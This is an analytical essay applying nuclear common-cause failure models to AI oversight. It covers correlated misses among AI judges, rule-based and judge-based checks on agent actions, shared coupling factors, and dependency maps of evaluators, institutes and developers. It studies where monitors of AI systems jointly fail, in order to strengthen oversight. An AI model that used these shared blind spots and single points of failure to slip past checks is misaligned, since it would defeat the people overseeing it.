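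Some evidence suggests that β for AI systems is well above the nuclear values. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which adapts the beta-factor model to audits of AI agents, cites a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of votes from n judges as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. If nine judges are equivalent to two votes, ρ is about 0.44. If two overseers each missed 20% of flaws and their misses had that correlation, both would miss the same flaw in 0.2² + 0.44 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 11% of cases. The beta-factor model gives the same result with β = 0.5.

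That is not an estimate for METR and the AI Security Institute, because judges that grade answers do a narrower job than an organization whose staff can design new tests and question a developer. But overseers increasingly use AI models to help check other models, and two bodies that relied heavily on such help could acquire some of this correlation even if their staff never spoke to each other.

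### Unequal overseers

All the calculations so far assume that every body has the same miss rate and that every pair has the same exposure to shared causes. These assumptions fit four identical valves better than they fit a developer's safety team, a nonprofit and a government institute.

Even with two checkers, unequal miss rates make β ambiguous. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) pairs a human who finds 80% of hazards with an AI system that finds 60%, and puts the probability that both miss a hazard at 8%. That is 0.2 × 0.4, the result under independence, although the paper's argument requires only that the errors be weakly correlated. If an analyst adds a β of 0.3, it could mean 30% of the human's misses, which gives a joint miss rate of about 11%, or 30% of the AI's, which gives about 14%. Stating the shared misses as a percentage of all hazards is clearer.

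Averaging the overseers' miss rates can produce impossible answers when one overseer is much stronger than the rest. Suppose a safety team with full access misses 5% of dangerous flaws, while an evaluator and an institute each miss 35%. The average is 25%, and with a β of 0.3 the beta-factor model gives a joint miss rate of 8%. The true joint rate cannot exceed 5%, because any flaw that all three miss is one the safety team missed.

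The average also hides how much the group depends on its strongest member, the safety team. If either weaker body closed, the joint miss rate would still be at most 5%. If the safety team lost its access, the joint miss rate of the other two would be about 17%, with the same β. The symmetric model predicts a rise from 8% to about 11% whichever body drops out.

Unequal exposure to shared causes matters just as much. In the earlier example of three bodies that each miss 20% of flaws, suppose the evaluator and the institute run the same test, with a β of 0.3 between them, while the safety team shares no causes with either. The evaluator and the institute both miss 8% of flaws, and the safety team misses a fifth of those, so the joint miss rate is 1.6%. Wrongly putting all three in one common-cause group gives 6.3%. Out of 1,000 flaws, the safety team catches 64 that the other two miss, but the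 wrong grouping makes it appear to catch only 17.

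## Hard cases: why separately built checks miss the same things

Two overseers can miss the same flaws even if they share no staff, tools or procedures, because some flaws are hard for anyone to find. The beta-factor model treats all flaws as equally hard to find, so it attributes any joint misses beyond those expected by chance to shared causes.

### Flaws that differ in difficulty

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make programs redundant. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA memorandum, modeled what happens when some inputs are harder to handle than others.

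Applied to oversight, let θ be the probability that a body misses a particular flaw. It is near zero for an obvious flaw and near one for a flaw that current methods cannot detect. The average of θ over all flaws is p, the body's overall miss rate. If two bodies work separately, they both miss a flaw of difficulty θ with probability θ². Averaging over all flaws gives

P(both miss) = average of θ² = p² + Var(θ),

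where Var(θ), the variance, measures how much flaws differ in difficulty. A variance cannot be negative, so the joint miss rate is never below the p² expected under independence, and it equals p² only if all flaws are equally hard. For three bodies, the joint miss rate is the average of θ³.

Suppose a body has a 0.1 probability of missing each flaw in 90% of cases and always misses the flaw in the other 10%. Its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 19%.

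| Bodies | Joint miss rate | Joint miss rate if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 10.9% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 10.1% | 0.7% |

The bodies never influence each other in this example, but a miss by one is evidence that the flaw is hard. Hard flaws make up 10% of all flaws but 53% of those the first body misses. The second body therefore misses 57% of what the first missed, and the third misses 93% of what both missed.

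Getting better at finding easy flaws hardly changes how often two bodies both miss the same flaw. If every body halved its misses among the easy flaws, each body's miss rate would fall to 14.5%, but two bodies would still both miss 10.2% of all flaws. If a new method instead let every body find half of the hard flaws, each body's miss rate would fall by about the same amount, to 14%, but the joint rate would drop to 3.4%.

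### Methods with different weak spots

Eckhardt and Lee assume that the versions are a random sample from one population of possible programs, so a given input is equally hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions made by different methods, which may find different things hard. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, derives a formula of the same form for an AI system that writes software and another that checks it. For two overseers using methods A and B, it becomes

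P(both miss) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the flaws that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easier for the other. When it is negative, the two methods are less likely to both miss a flaw than if they failed independently.

Suppose half of all flaws show up mainly in a model's behavior and half mainly in the developer's training records. An evaluator who tests behavior misses 10% of the behavioral flaws and 30% of the record flaws, while an inspector who reads the records misses 30% of the behavioral flaws and 10% of the record flaws. Each misses 20% overall. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of each kind, compared with 4% if their misses were independent overall. Two evaluators who both tested behavior would jointly miss 5%.

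Real methods may not complement each other so well. Ghanem notes that if a single underlying difficulty makes a case harder for both methods, the covariance cannot be negative.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment testing whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared 241 outputs per test with those of a trusted reference program.

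The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests. The first common faults the researchers examined all involved programs from both universities, so teaching at a single university could not explain them.

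Many of the mistakes concerned geometry. To check whether three points lie on a line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. If the points are on a line, the angle is 180 degrees when that point lies between the other two and zero when it does not. More than one student forgot one of these two cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

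Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and found that the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had troubled them most. They also suggested that compilers and testing remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Something similar may happen in AI oversight. If a developer's safety team fixes the flaws it finds before an outside evaluator sees the model, the flaws that remain are harder to find. In the example above, the evaluator's miss rate would be 57% instead of 19%, even though it is as competent as the safety team.

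### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading proponent of N-version programming, rejected the result, as did several of his former students. They argued that the programs were developed casually and tested too little, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own experiment, which had found very few identical mistakes.

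Knight and Leveson answered their critics about five years after their first report, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The 200 tests had only screened programs that the students had already tested themselves. Those programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier Los Angeles experiment, though they granted that the Los Angeles inputs may have been harder. They also argued that their critics' count of identical mistakes did not test independence, because two different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics' 64-page specification had prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ.

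This is one side's account, but a later NASA experiment supports it. Researchers at four universities produced 20 programs with a method close to the one the critics recommended, and a team that included one of the critics again rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the paper on that experiment, also explains in its abstract why the success of redundant hardware may not carry over to software. Hardware parts can wear out independently, while software fails because of mistakes in its design.

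Redundancy still helped in the 1986 experiment. Groups of three programs that decided by vote failed on 0.004% of inputs, about one seventeenth of the average for single programs. If the programs had failed independently at their recorded rates, the groups would have failed on about 0.0001% of inputs.

### The same program written by AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. Their 69 attempts at the same specification used five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200-test screen and went on to a million tests.

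More than half of the 48 programs never failed. On 429 tests, however, two or more programs failed, compared with the 115 such tests expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. They had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is often larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in the work of several agents. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same tests.

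Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 and the maximum from 10,469 to 419. Voting corrects a mistake that only one program in the group makes, but not one that two of the three share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a broader study. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs gave only 43–44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and about 25% when one model had written all of them. Changing the programming language or the prompt made little difference. Failures overlapped even more on extreme inputs, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

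### Language models that grade other models

Several oversight bodies may use language models to grade test results, and different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but accurate models from different companies also tended to make the same mistakes.

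The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not measure how often both are wrong (the joint miss rate). It still matters for grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overrated weaker models because it accepted any wrong answer that it would have given itself. Two institutes with judges from different companies could therefore both pass the same bad answer.

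*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that nine AI judges amount to about two independent votes. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human answers counted as correct. Each judge was wrong on 28–36% of 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of them, compared with less than 0.1% expected if their errors were independent. The judges' majority vote was no better than the best single judge, except on one dataset, where its lead was within the noise.

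Oversight bodies need only one alarm, not a majority, so the 5.1% matters more to them than the accuracy of the vote. It is still much lower than any single judge's error rate. Kohli also estimates that panels of people are roughly twice as independent as panels of AI judges, though that estimate comes from pooled answers rather than from tracking individuals.

Researchers disagree on whether better models will share fewer mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues found less overlap between the tests failed by stronger models' programs and those failed by other models' programs. The two studies used different tasks and different measures, so both findings could be right.

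### Fixed rules beside an AI judge

A check that works differently may add more than another AI judge. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied checks on the actions of AI agents, which can delete a database or publish a password with a single command. The data contained 560 proposed actions that should have been blocked. Four AI judges read each action, and 174 fixed rules searched its text for dangerous patterns.

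| Pair of checks | Individual miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Observed joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |

Yang expresses such results as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is how many independent checks, all equally good, would produce the observed joint miss rate:

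n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two judges, g is 0.105 and n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3. For the rules and the judge, n is about 2, the value for two independent checks.

Two checks with equal miss rates that always miss the same cases count as one layer. If their miss rates differ, the minimum count is higher than one, so a count above one does not show that the second check adds protection. An overseer that misses 5% of cases and one that misses 35% count as about 1.5 layers even if the weaker one catches nothing that the stronger one missed.

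Across all pairs, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules with one judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. These figures count an action as caught if the check referred it to a human. If referrals count as misses because nobody handles them, the ranges are 1.2 to 1.4 for two judges and 1.9 to 2.1 for the rules with one judge.

A check's accuracy on its own did not predict how much it added to the others. With referrals counted as misses, the rules and the average judge each missed 13–14% of the actions. Yang then took each possible group of three judges and counted how many of the group's missed actions one more check would catch. Over the four groups, the rules caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22. With referrals counted as catches, the rules caught 31 and a fourth judge caught 21. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule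 set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught no action that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions by itself but still added nine catches.

These results may overstate how well the rules work, because the developers had tuned or corrected the rules using most of the actions in the data. On a less familiar set, the rules missed 53%. On data from another research team, the pairs of rules and judge were about midway between complete dependence and independence. Yang also ran a preplanned test that could have established independence, but it did not. None of the data came from an opponent looking for actions that would get past both checks.

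### Difficulty or a shared cause

An analyst can't easily tell from records of joint misses whether difficulty or a shared cause produced them. In the worked example, difficulty alone made two bodies jointly miss 10.9% of flaws. An analyst who fitted the beta-factor model to that rate would get a β of about 0.53 and predict that three bodies would jointly miss 10.2%, close to the correct 10.1%.

Writing separate tests will help if the bodies use the same faulty test. But if no current method can detect a flaw, separate tests will miss it too, and the bodies need a better method.

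Researchers try to separate the two explanations by scoring each case's difficulty and checking whether joint failures remain excessive among equally hard cases. Their results vary widely. Difficulty accounted for 7–14% of the shortfall in accuracy on Kohli's main dataset and 32–62% of the excess joint misses by Yang's judges. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attributes 71% of the association between most of the safeguards it studied to difficulty.

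These are shares of different quantities, but part of the spread probably comes from how each study measured difficulty. Kohli used disagreement among people, which misses items that are easy for people but hard for models. Yang used the errors of other checks. If all AI judges have the same blind spot because their training data was similar, that method counts it as difficulty. When Yang added the fixed rules to the checks used for scoring, difficulty's share fell from 54–62% to 32–48%. Yang concludes that the data cannot determine difficulty's share.

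Faulty test questions can also make separately built checks appear to miss the same things. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small comparison in which four models from two companies were all marked wrong on six of 46 science questions. That could reflect similar training or a common misconception, but some of the official answers may also have been wrong. A list of known flaws used to test overseers would need checking for similar errors.

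### From software to institutions

The formulas also apply to institutions, because they require only that flaws differ in difficulty and that the bodies work separately on each one. The size of the effect does not carry over, because the tenfold excess of joint failures in 1986 was possible because the programs almost never failed. If two overseers each miss 20% of flaws, the flaws missed by both can be at most 20% of the total, which is five times the 4% expected under independence.

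High miss rates do make dependence easier to measure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence between programs that must hardly ever fail. Overseers miss flaws more often, so a much smaller experiment could be informative. Of 200 known flaws, about 22 would get past both bodies in the worked example, compared with 7 if the bodies missed flaws independently. Getting 200 known flaws is difficult, though, and might require planting them. Knight and Leveson could generate a million inputs and check every answer against a reference program, but oversight has no equivalent.

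Unlike finished programs, institutions also keep changing. Their staff read one another's reports, move from one institution to another and revise their methods after a failure. This can spread a better method, but it can also give every institution the same weakness. The 1986 experiment barred students from discussing their work, so it could not measure either effect.

Formal separation is a poor guide to whether two bodies will make similar mistakes. Under the engineering standard IEEE 1012, a checker is independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem points out that two organizations can meet all three conditions and still have the same blind spots because they license the same AI model. Researchers have measured this overlap between pairs of AI systems, but not yet across systems that write, defend and attack software. Ghanem presents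 overlap across those systems as a hypothesis. People who check an AI system's work can also lose their independence if they read its verdict before forming their own view.

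## A checklist of what oversight bodies share

Nuclear analysts have long categorized the features that redundant units share. Their categories are a starting point for finding the links that remain between AI overseers despite their formal separation.

### Coupling factors in nuclear plants

American analysts give each common-cause failure in their database one code for its cause and another for its coupling factor. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) lists 16 causes and 11 coupling factors. The coupling factors fall into three classes.

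| Class | What the units share | Plant event |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Component design, system layout, manufacturing or installation | Uneven steam flow made the discs of three check valves hammer against their seats, and the valves failed to open |
| Operation | Schedule, procedure or staff for maintenance and testing; procedure or staff for operating the plant | Closed valves on both emergency feedwater lines at Three Mile Island in 1979 blocked the backup water supply for eight minutes |
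| Environment | Internal conditions, such as the fluid passing through, or external ones, such as the room | The 2011 tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi left only one of the site's emergency generators supplying power |

The three check valves had similar internal damage, which investigators eventually attributed to inadequate design. Errors people make before an accident begins are the closest nuclear parallel to an oversight body missing a problem. At Three Mile Island, for example, the valves had probably stayed closed since a test two days earlier. An international report on such errors, which OurEnergyPolicy summarizes, covers 51 events in which every exposed unit failed. Standard analyses of human reliability leave out many of the dependencies involved.

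Nine countries were pooling their records as of 2023, according to ICDE's *Project introduction*. Their shared coding scheme, in OECD NEA's *ICDE General Coding Guidelines* (2011), has the same three classes as the American one. It combines manufacturing and installation faults under one code and includes a general code for each class, which analysts use when an event fits several subclasses or none, or when the report is too vague to tell.

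Analysts in both schemes also grade their confidence that the failures had the same cause. OECD NEA's grades of "high", "medium", "low" and "no" correspond to American scores of 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. A second scale with the same scores measures how badly each unit was impaired. Overseers could use both scales. Suppose one body misses a dangerous ability completely (1) and another reports it but badly understates it (0.5). If an analyst has strong but indirect evidence that both relied on the same faulty test (0.5), the case would count as 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of a joint miss with a shared cause.

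One of the international rules would work badly for overseers. OECD NEA tells analysts to grade the shared cause as high if a report contains no information about causes. That is reasonable for pumps, which seldom fail together by chance. But overseers miss flaws often enough that several can miss the same one by coincidence, and the rule would count those coincidences as common-cause failures wherever the records gave no cause.

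### Seven questions for AI overseers

The checklist below applies the nuclear classes to AI oversight. The joint misses are invented.

| What the bodies share | Nuclear counterpart | Question to ask | Joint miss it could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence source | Internal environment | If the developer's account left out a flaw, could any body still learn of it? | Every body relies on a log that omits failed tests |
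| Test suite or grading model | Component design | Could one error in a test or grader change every body's result? | Every grader marks the same dangerous answer as safe |
| Threat list | System layout | Did the bodies choose separately which dangers to look for? | Nobody tests for a danger missing from the list |
| Staff or training | Maintenance and test staff | Did the people who would spot the flaw learn the job in the same place? | Former colleagues all dismiss the same warning sign |
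| Written framework | Procedure | If the document that the bodies check against were wrong, would any of them notice? | Every body confirms that a model is below a threshold that is too high |
| Review date | Test schedule | Does every review end before the same event? | The developer changes the model after the last review |
| Political or commercial pressure | External environment | Who could punish or reward every body for the same decision? | Every body treats an ambiguous result as a pass |

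The counterparts to shared environmental conditions are the least obvious. Evidence is like the water that runs through a set of pumps, so if it is contaminated at the source, every body that uses it is exposed. Political or commercial pressure is more like the temperature of a room, which affects all the equipment inside, regardless of manufacturer.

The evidence of coupling is strongest for grading models. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies share many mistakes, so two bodies can't assume that using different grading models removes the coupling. The evidence is weaker for overseers' shared training. In the 1986 programming experiment, students at two universities made some of the same mistakes, so hiring overseers from different places may not make their errors independent either.

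For the other entries, documented conditions could lead to a joint miss but do not show that one happened. The UK's AI Security Institute cannot compel disclosure, so it may have only the evidence a developer chooses to provide. The EU's Code of Practice requires state-of-the-art risk modeling, but the experts consulted by Jackson and colleagues could not agree on what that is. If most developers settled on one method, auditors checking against the Code might all approve the same weakness. The UK institute's two changes of mandate show that politics can alter what a body looks for, but a joint miss would also require similar changes elsewhere.

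Removing one coupling factor leaves the others in place. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, makes this point about emergency generators. Using generators with significantly different designs might protect against a shared design flaw, but the generators would probably still share an environment and maintenance practices. Similarly, an evaluator that writes its own tests may still get all its evidence from the developer and finish on the same day as everyone else.

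### Better training and shared blind spots

The checklist covers coupling factors because addressing root causes can improve every oversight body without making the bodies less alike. If better training prevented half of the shared misses and half of the separate ones, the fraction of misses that are shared would stay the same.

Training can also raise the joint miss rate. Suppose three bodies each miss 20% of flaws, including 6 percentage points from causes that defeat all three. Their joint miss rate is 6.3%. They then send their staff on the same course. The course halves their separate misses from 14% to 7%, but it also teaches that a certain warning sign is harmless, which adds 2 percentage points of shared misses. Each body now misses only 15% of flaws, but the joint miss rate rises to 0.08 + 0.07³ = 8.0%.

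If three courses were written separately and each contained a different error of the same size, each body would again miss 15%. The joint rate would be 0.06 + 0.09³ = 6.1%. A government that looked only at each body's own record would conclude that the shared course worked as well as the separate ones.

### Matching defenses to causes

Engineers use a cause–defense matrix to check whether their protections address the right problems. The rows list possible causes of joint failure, and the columns list defenses. In each cell, engineers judge how much the defense would reduce the cause or weaken the coupling that spreads it. If a row has no useful entries, none of the listed defenses protects against that cause.

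Defenses against common-cause failure in nuclear plants include diversity, barriers, staggered testing and added redundancy. In AI oversight, diversity could mean using a different test or source of evidence. A barrier could be funding that officials cannot cut, or a rule that reviewers reach a verdict before reading anyone else's. Staggering spreads reviews over time, and redundancy adds another body much like the existing ones. The ratings below are judgments about invented cases.

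| Cause of a miss | Diversity | Barriers | Staggered reviews | Another similar body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's logs omit failed tests | Strong | None | Weak | None |
| A shared test has a wrong answer key | Strong | None | Weak | None |
| Reviewers read another body's verdict first | Weak | Strong | None | None |
| The developer changes the model after every review has ended | None | None | Strong | None |
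| Officials want no delay to a release | None | Strong | Weak | None |
| One tester makes a slip | None | None | None | Strong |

Adding a similar oversight body protects only against a tester's mistake, because the new body would be exposed to all the other causes of failure too. Using different tests protects against a wrong answer key, but not against officials who want a quick release.

Defenses can also interfere with one another. Staggered reviews give some protection against a wrong answer key because the first body to notice the error can warn those that have not started. A barrier that stopped the bodies from discussing their work would prevent that warning. Staggering may also make copying easier, since later reviewers can read earlier verdicts. A rule could allow warnings about faulty tests while keeping verdicts private.

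Diversity should not displace routine maintenance. Ma and Kvarfordt classified American common-cause events from 1997 to 2020 by the defense that could have prevented them. Changes to maintenance programs ranked first and diversity fourth, though diversity ranked third among complete failures, in which every unit in the group failed. For AI overseers, the equivalent of maintenance would include correcting answer keys and updating threat lists. This work removes errors that would otherwise reach every oversight body, although it leaves the coupling between them in place.

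### Whether to put shared pressure first

Recent nuclear figures seem to support putting political and commercial pressure at the top of the checklist. At a conference in July 2026, Ma and colleagues presented causal alpha factors, which analysts calculate separately for each kind of cause. If human error caused 100 failure events in pairs of pumps, and three disabled both pumps, the factor for human error would be 0.03. The priors for these factors differ widely by cause.

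| Kind of cause | Prior compared with the generic value |
|---|---|
| Environment | 2–3 times as high |
| Design, manufacture or construction | 40–80% higher |
| Human | Up to 25% lower |
| Internal to the component | About 50% lower |
| Other or unknown | About 80% lower |

The pattern makes sense, because a hot room affects every pump in it, while a worn part usually disables only one. Pressure to approve a model could likewise reach every overseer, so a miss caused by that pressure seems more likely to be shared than a miss caused by one tester's mistake. But the nuclear figures add little to this argument.

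"Environment" in these data means physical conditions such as heat, fire, vibration and debris. If an official skips a test to avoid delaying a release, American analysts would code that as a human cause, because the official failed to follow a procedure. The prior for human causes is slightly below the generic value, so the result depends on whether the skipped test is treated as an environmental or a human cause.

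Extreme events also contribute to the high environmental value. Wishart and colleagues report that extreme environmental stress caused 21 common-cause events and about 64 independent failures from 2006 to 2020. The resulting alpha factor for pairs is 0.219, more than ten times the all-cause prior of 0.0205. Ma and Kvarfordt's highest estimates, about 0.15 for pairs, are for moving screens that debris blocks under such conditions. Wishart and colleagues argue that these failures are not random and that analysts should model them as consequences of the event that caused the stress. In AI oversight, a government's order to all its agencies would likewise belong in the fault tree, as decision D did, rather than in a common-cause parameter.

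The coding of causes is also unreliable. The American database allows only one cause per event, usually the most readily identifiable one. Wishart and colleagues cite an example from the coding manual in which a pump failed because of high humidity. A steam leak had made the room humid, but maintenance staff had also failed to seal the pump's control cabinet, so an analyst could reasonably blame either the environment or the staff. In one real case, the record of the joint event lists a construction error as the cause, while the records of the individual failures list an inadequate procedure. The same event therefore falls in the design group under the first coding and the human group under the second.

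Analysts may also investigate joint failures more thoroughly than single ones. Only two common-cause events in the database have an unknown cause, compared with about 438 independent failures. If many of those independent failures belong under the known causes, the alpha factors for those causes are too high. The same bias could easily appear in AI oversight, where a flaw that all the bodies missed would lead to an inquiry, while a flaw that only one missed might get a brief mention in a report.

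Kinds of cause are distinct from coupling factors, even when the coding is perfect. Wishart and colleagues note that one cause can spread through several coupling factors, and that a coupling factor can spread more than one cause. If the same maintenance crew had left two cabinets unsealed, both failures would have been coded as humidity, but the coupling factor could have been the crew. The checklist sorts overseers by what they share, so values sorted by cause cannot rank its entries directly.

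Many of the causal estimates are also extremely uncertain. About a quarter have an error factor (the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median) above 20, and 5% have one above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues consider anything above 20 effectively undetermined. Once Ma and colleagues add component data, the environmental values for pairs range from about the generic value to 16 times it. For pumps that fail to start, the human value is 0.019, nearly twice the generic 0.011, even though the human prior is below the generic one. Ma and colleagues prefer estimates specific to each type of component over the causal ones.

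Even a reliable causal alpha factor would not be enough to set priorities, because it leaves out how often the cause occurs. Suppose pressure causes 5% of a group's miss events and 60% of those are joint, while faulty tests cause 40% of the miss events and 25% of those are joint. Joint misses caused by pressure then make up 3% of all miss events, and those caused by faulty tests make up 10%, so the tests deserve attention first. In the American plants, shared design was the most common coupling factor from 1997 to 2020, although shared environment was the most common among complete failures from 2006 onward. Ma and Kvarfordt warn against using such counts to compare causal alpha factors, because they give slight and severe events the same weight.

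The matrix gives a better reason to ask about pressure early. Overseers that share a faulty test can protect themselves by writing a new one, but neither a new test nor another similar body would protect them from an official who can cut all their budgets.

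## Mapping who depends on whom

Two overseers can rely on the same organization without knowing it, because the reliance may run through a supplier's supplier. Analysts can find such links by drawing a directed graph. Its nodes are developers, evaluators, institutes, auditors, regulators, funders and makers of testing tools. Each edge points from a supplier to an organization that relies on it and is labeled with what the supplier provides: model access, evidence, money, staff, software or a legal mandate.

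Each developer needs its own map, since an institute may have access to one company's models but not another's. The arrows also need dates because some agreements are temporary. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), for example, runs for 36 months.

### A worked map

This invented map has seven nodes, three of which are oversight bodies: an evaluator (E), an institute (I) and an auditor (A).

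| Supplier | Recipient | What passes along the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (D) | Evaluator (E) | Model access |
| Developer (D) | Institute (I) | Model access |
| Developer (D) | Auditor (A) | Evidence, money |
| Government (G) | Institute (I) | Legal mandate, money |
| Foundation (F) | Evaluator (E) | Money |
| Foundation (F) | Toolkit maker (K) | Money |
| Toolkit maker (K) | Evaluator (E) | Software |
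| Toolkit maker (K) | Institute (I) | Software |

The analyst first assumes that every recipient needs all its suppliers. Removing a node then means supposing that whatever it supplies is missing or wrong.

Analysts find what two bodies share by following the arrows backward from each. The evaluator depends on D, F and K. The institute depends on D, G and K, and through K on F. The evaluator and the institute share the developer (D), the toolkit maker (K) and the foundation (F), while the auditor shares only the developer with either of them. A list of the institute's direct suppliers would have left out the foundation, because the institute takes no money from it.

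Analysts next remove each supplier in turn. Removing the developer stops all three bodies from reporting. Removing either the toolkit maker or the foundation stops the evaluator and the institute, and removing the government stops only the institute. The developer is so a single point of failure, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* treats as a weakness in any institution meant to hold up under stress.

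The developer is therefore the only node whose removal silences everyone by itself. If the developer does not fail, silencing everyone requires the auditor to fail together with K, or F, or both E and I, or both E and G. These combinations are minimal cut sets, with organizations in place of failures. Seven nodes have only 127 combinations, so a computer can check them all.

### A second source of evidence

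We can add a cloud provider (C) as an eighth node. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reasoning of frontier AI agents runs through a few cloud providers, which can see traffic that today's safety monitors cannot, and recommends formal arrangements for sharing such data. Suppose the provider gives the institute logs that would reveal the flaw even without the developer's help or the toolkit.

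The developer's failure alone is then no longer enough. The institute, the government or the cloud provider must fail at the same time as the developer, so the smallest sets have two members.

One more dependency could undo this gain. Eight nodes allow 56 possible arrows, and the map uses nine. Any one of five others would create a single point of failure again if the dependency were strict. Two of these run between the developer and the cloud provider, one in each direction, and two run between the developer and the government in the same way. The fifth would make the developer depend on the institute. Anyone checking this map should therefore look at contracts between the developer, its cloud provider and the government before looking at who funds the evaluator. For Google, which has its own cloud business, the developer and the cloud provider may be the same company.

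### Documented ties in late 2026

Model access is the most widely shared dependency among real overseers. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gets priority technical access to Google DeepMind's models under a voluntary, legally non-binding 2025 memorandum. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary too.

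The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has added "Super Intelligence" to its name and is now CAISSI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, often on versions with weakened safeguards. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the center has renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

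METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on risk assessments. It accepts no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free computing credit from them. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer. Each company could decide which of its nonpublic evidence METR published, but none had editorial control. A company's consent therefore matters both for finding a danger and for telling the public about it.

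The memorandum with Google also creates one of the problematic ties in the worked map, an arrow from the developer to the government. Besides model access, it covers AI tools for British scientists and a possible version of Google's Gemini for government departments. The department that signed it also oversees UK AISI. The memorandum rules out any advantage for Google in procurement and gives Google no say in the institute's findings, so the dependency is loose at most. Still, a dispute over a test result could put these other benefits at risk.

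Some testers depend on the same software. A METR engineer quoted in UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* calls Inspect, the institute's toolkit for running and scoring tests, "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the evaluator had run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework, but decided after a three-month trial to retire that framework and build all new tests on Inspect.

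Two bodies that both use Inspect but write their own tests share only the machinery for running and scoring them. Inspect Evals, a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests, links its users more closely. In its funding appeal *Inspect Evals*, Arcadia Impact, the nonprofit that runs the collection, lists UK AISI, METR and the US center among the users and asks for $50,000 to keep it going. If the money ran out, the tests would still be available, but errors in them might go uncorrected. Developers also supply tools, such as Anthropic's Petri, a framework for testing alignment that UK AISI lists among Inspect's extensions. An evaluator that used Petri on a Claude model would get both the model and part of the test from Anthropic.

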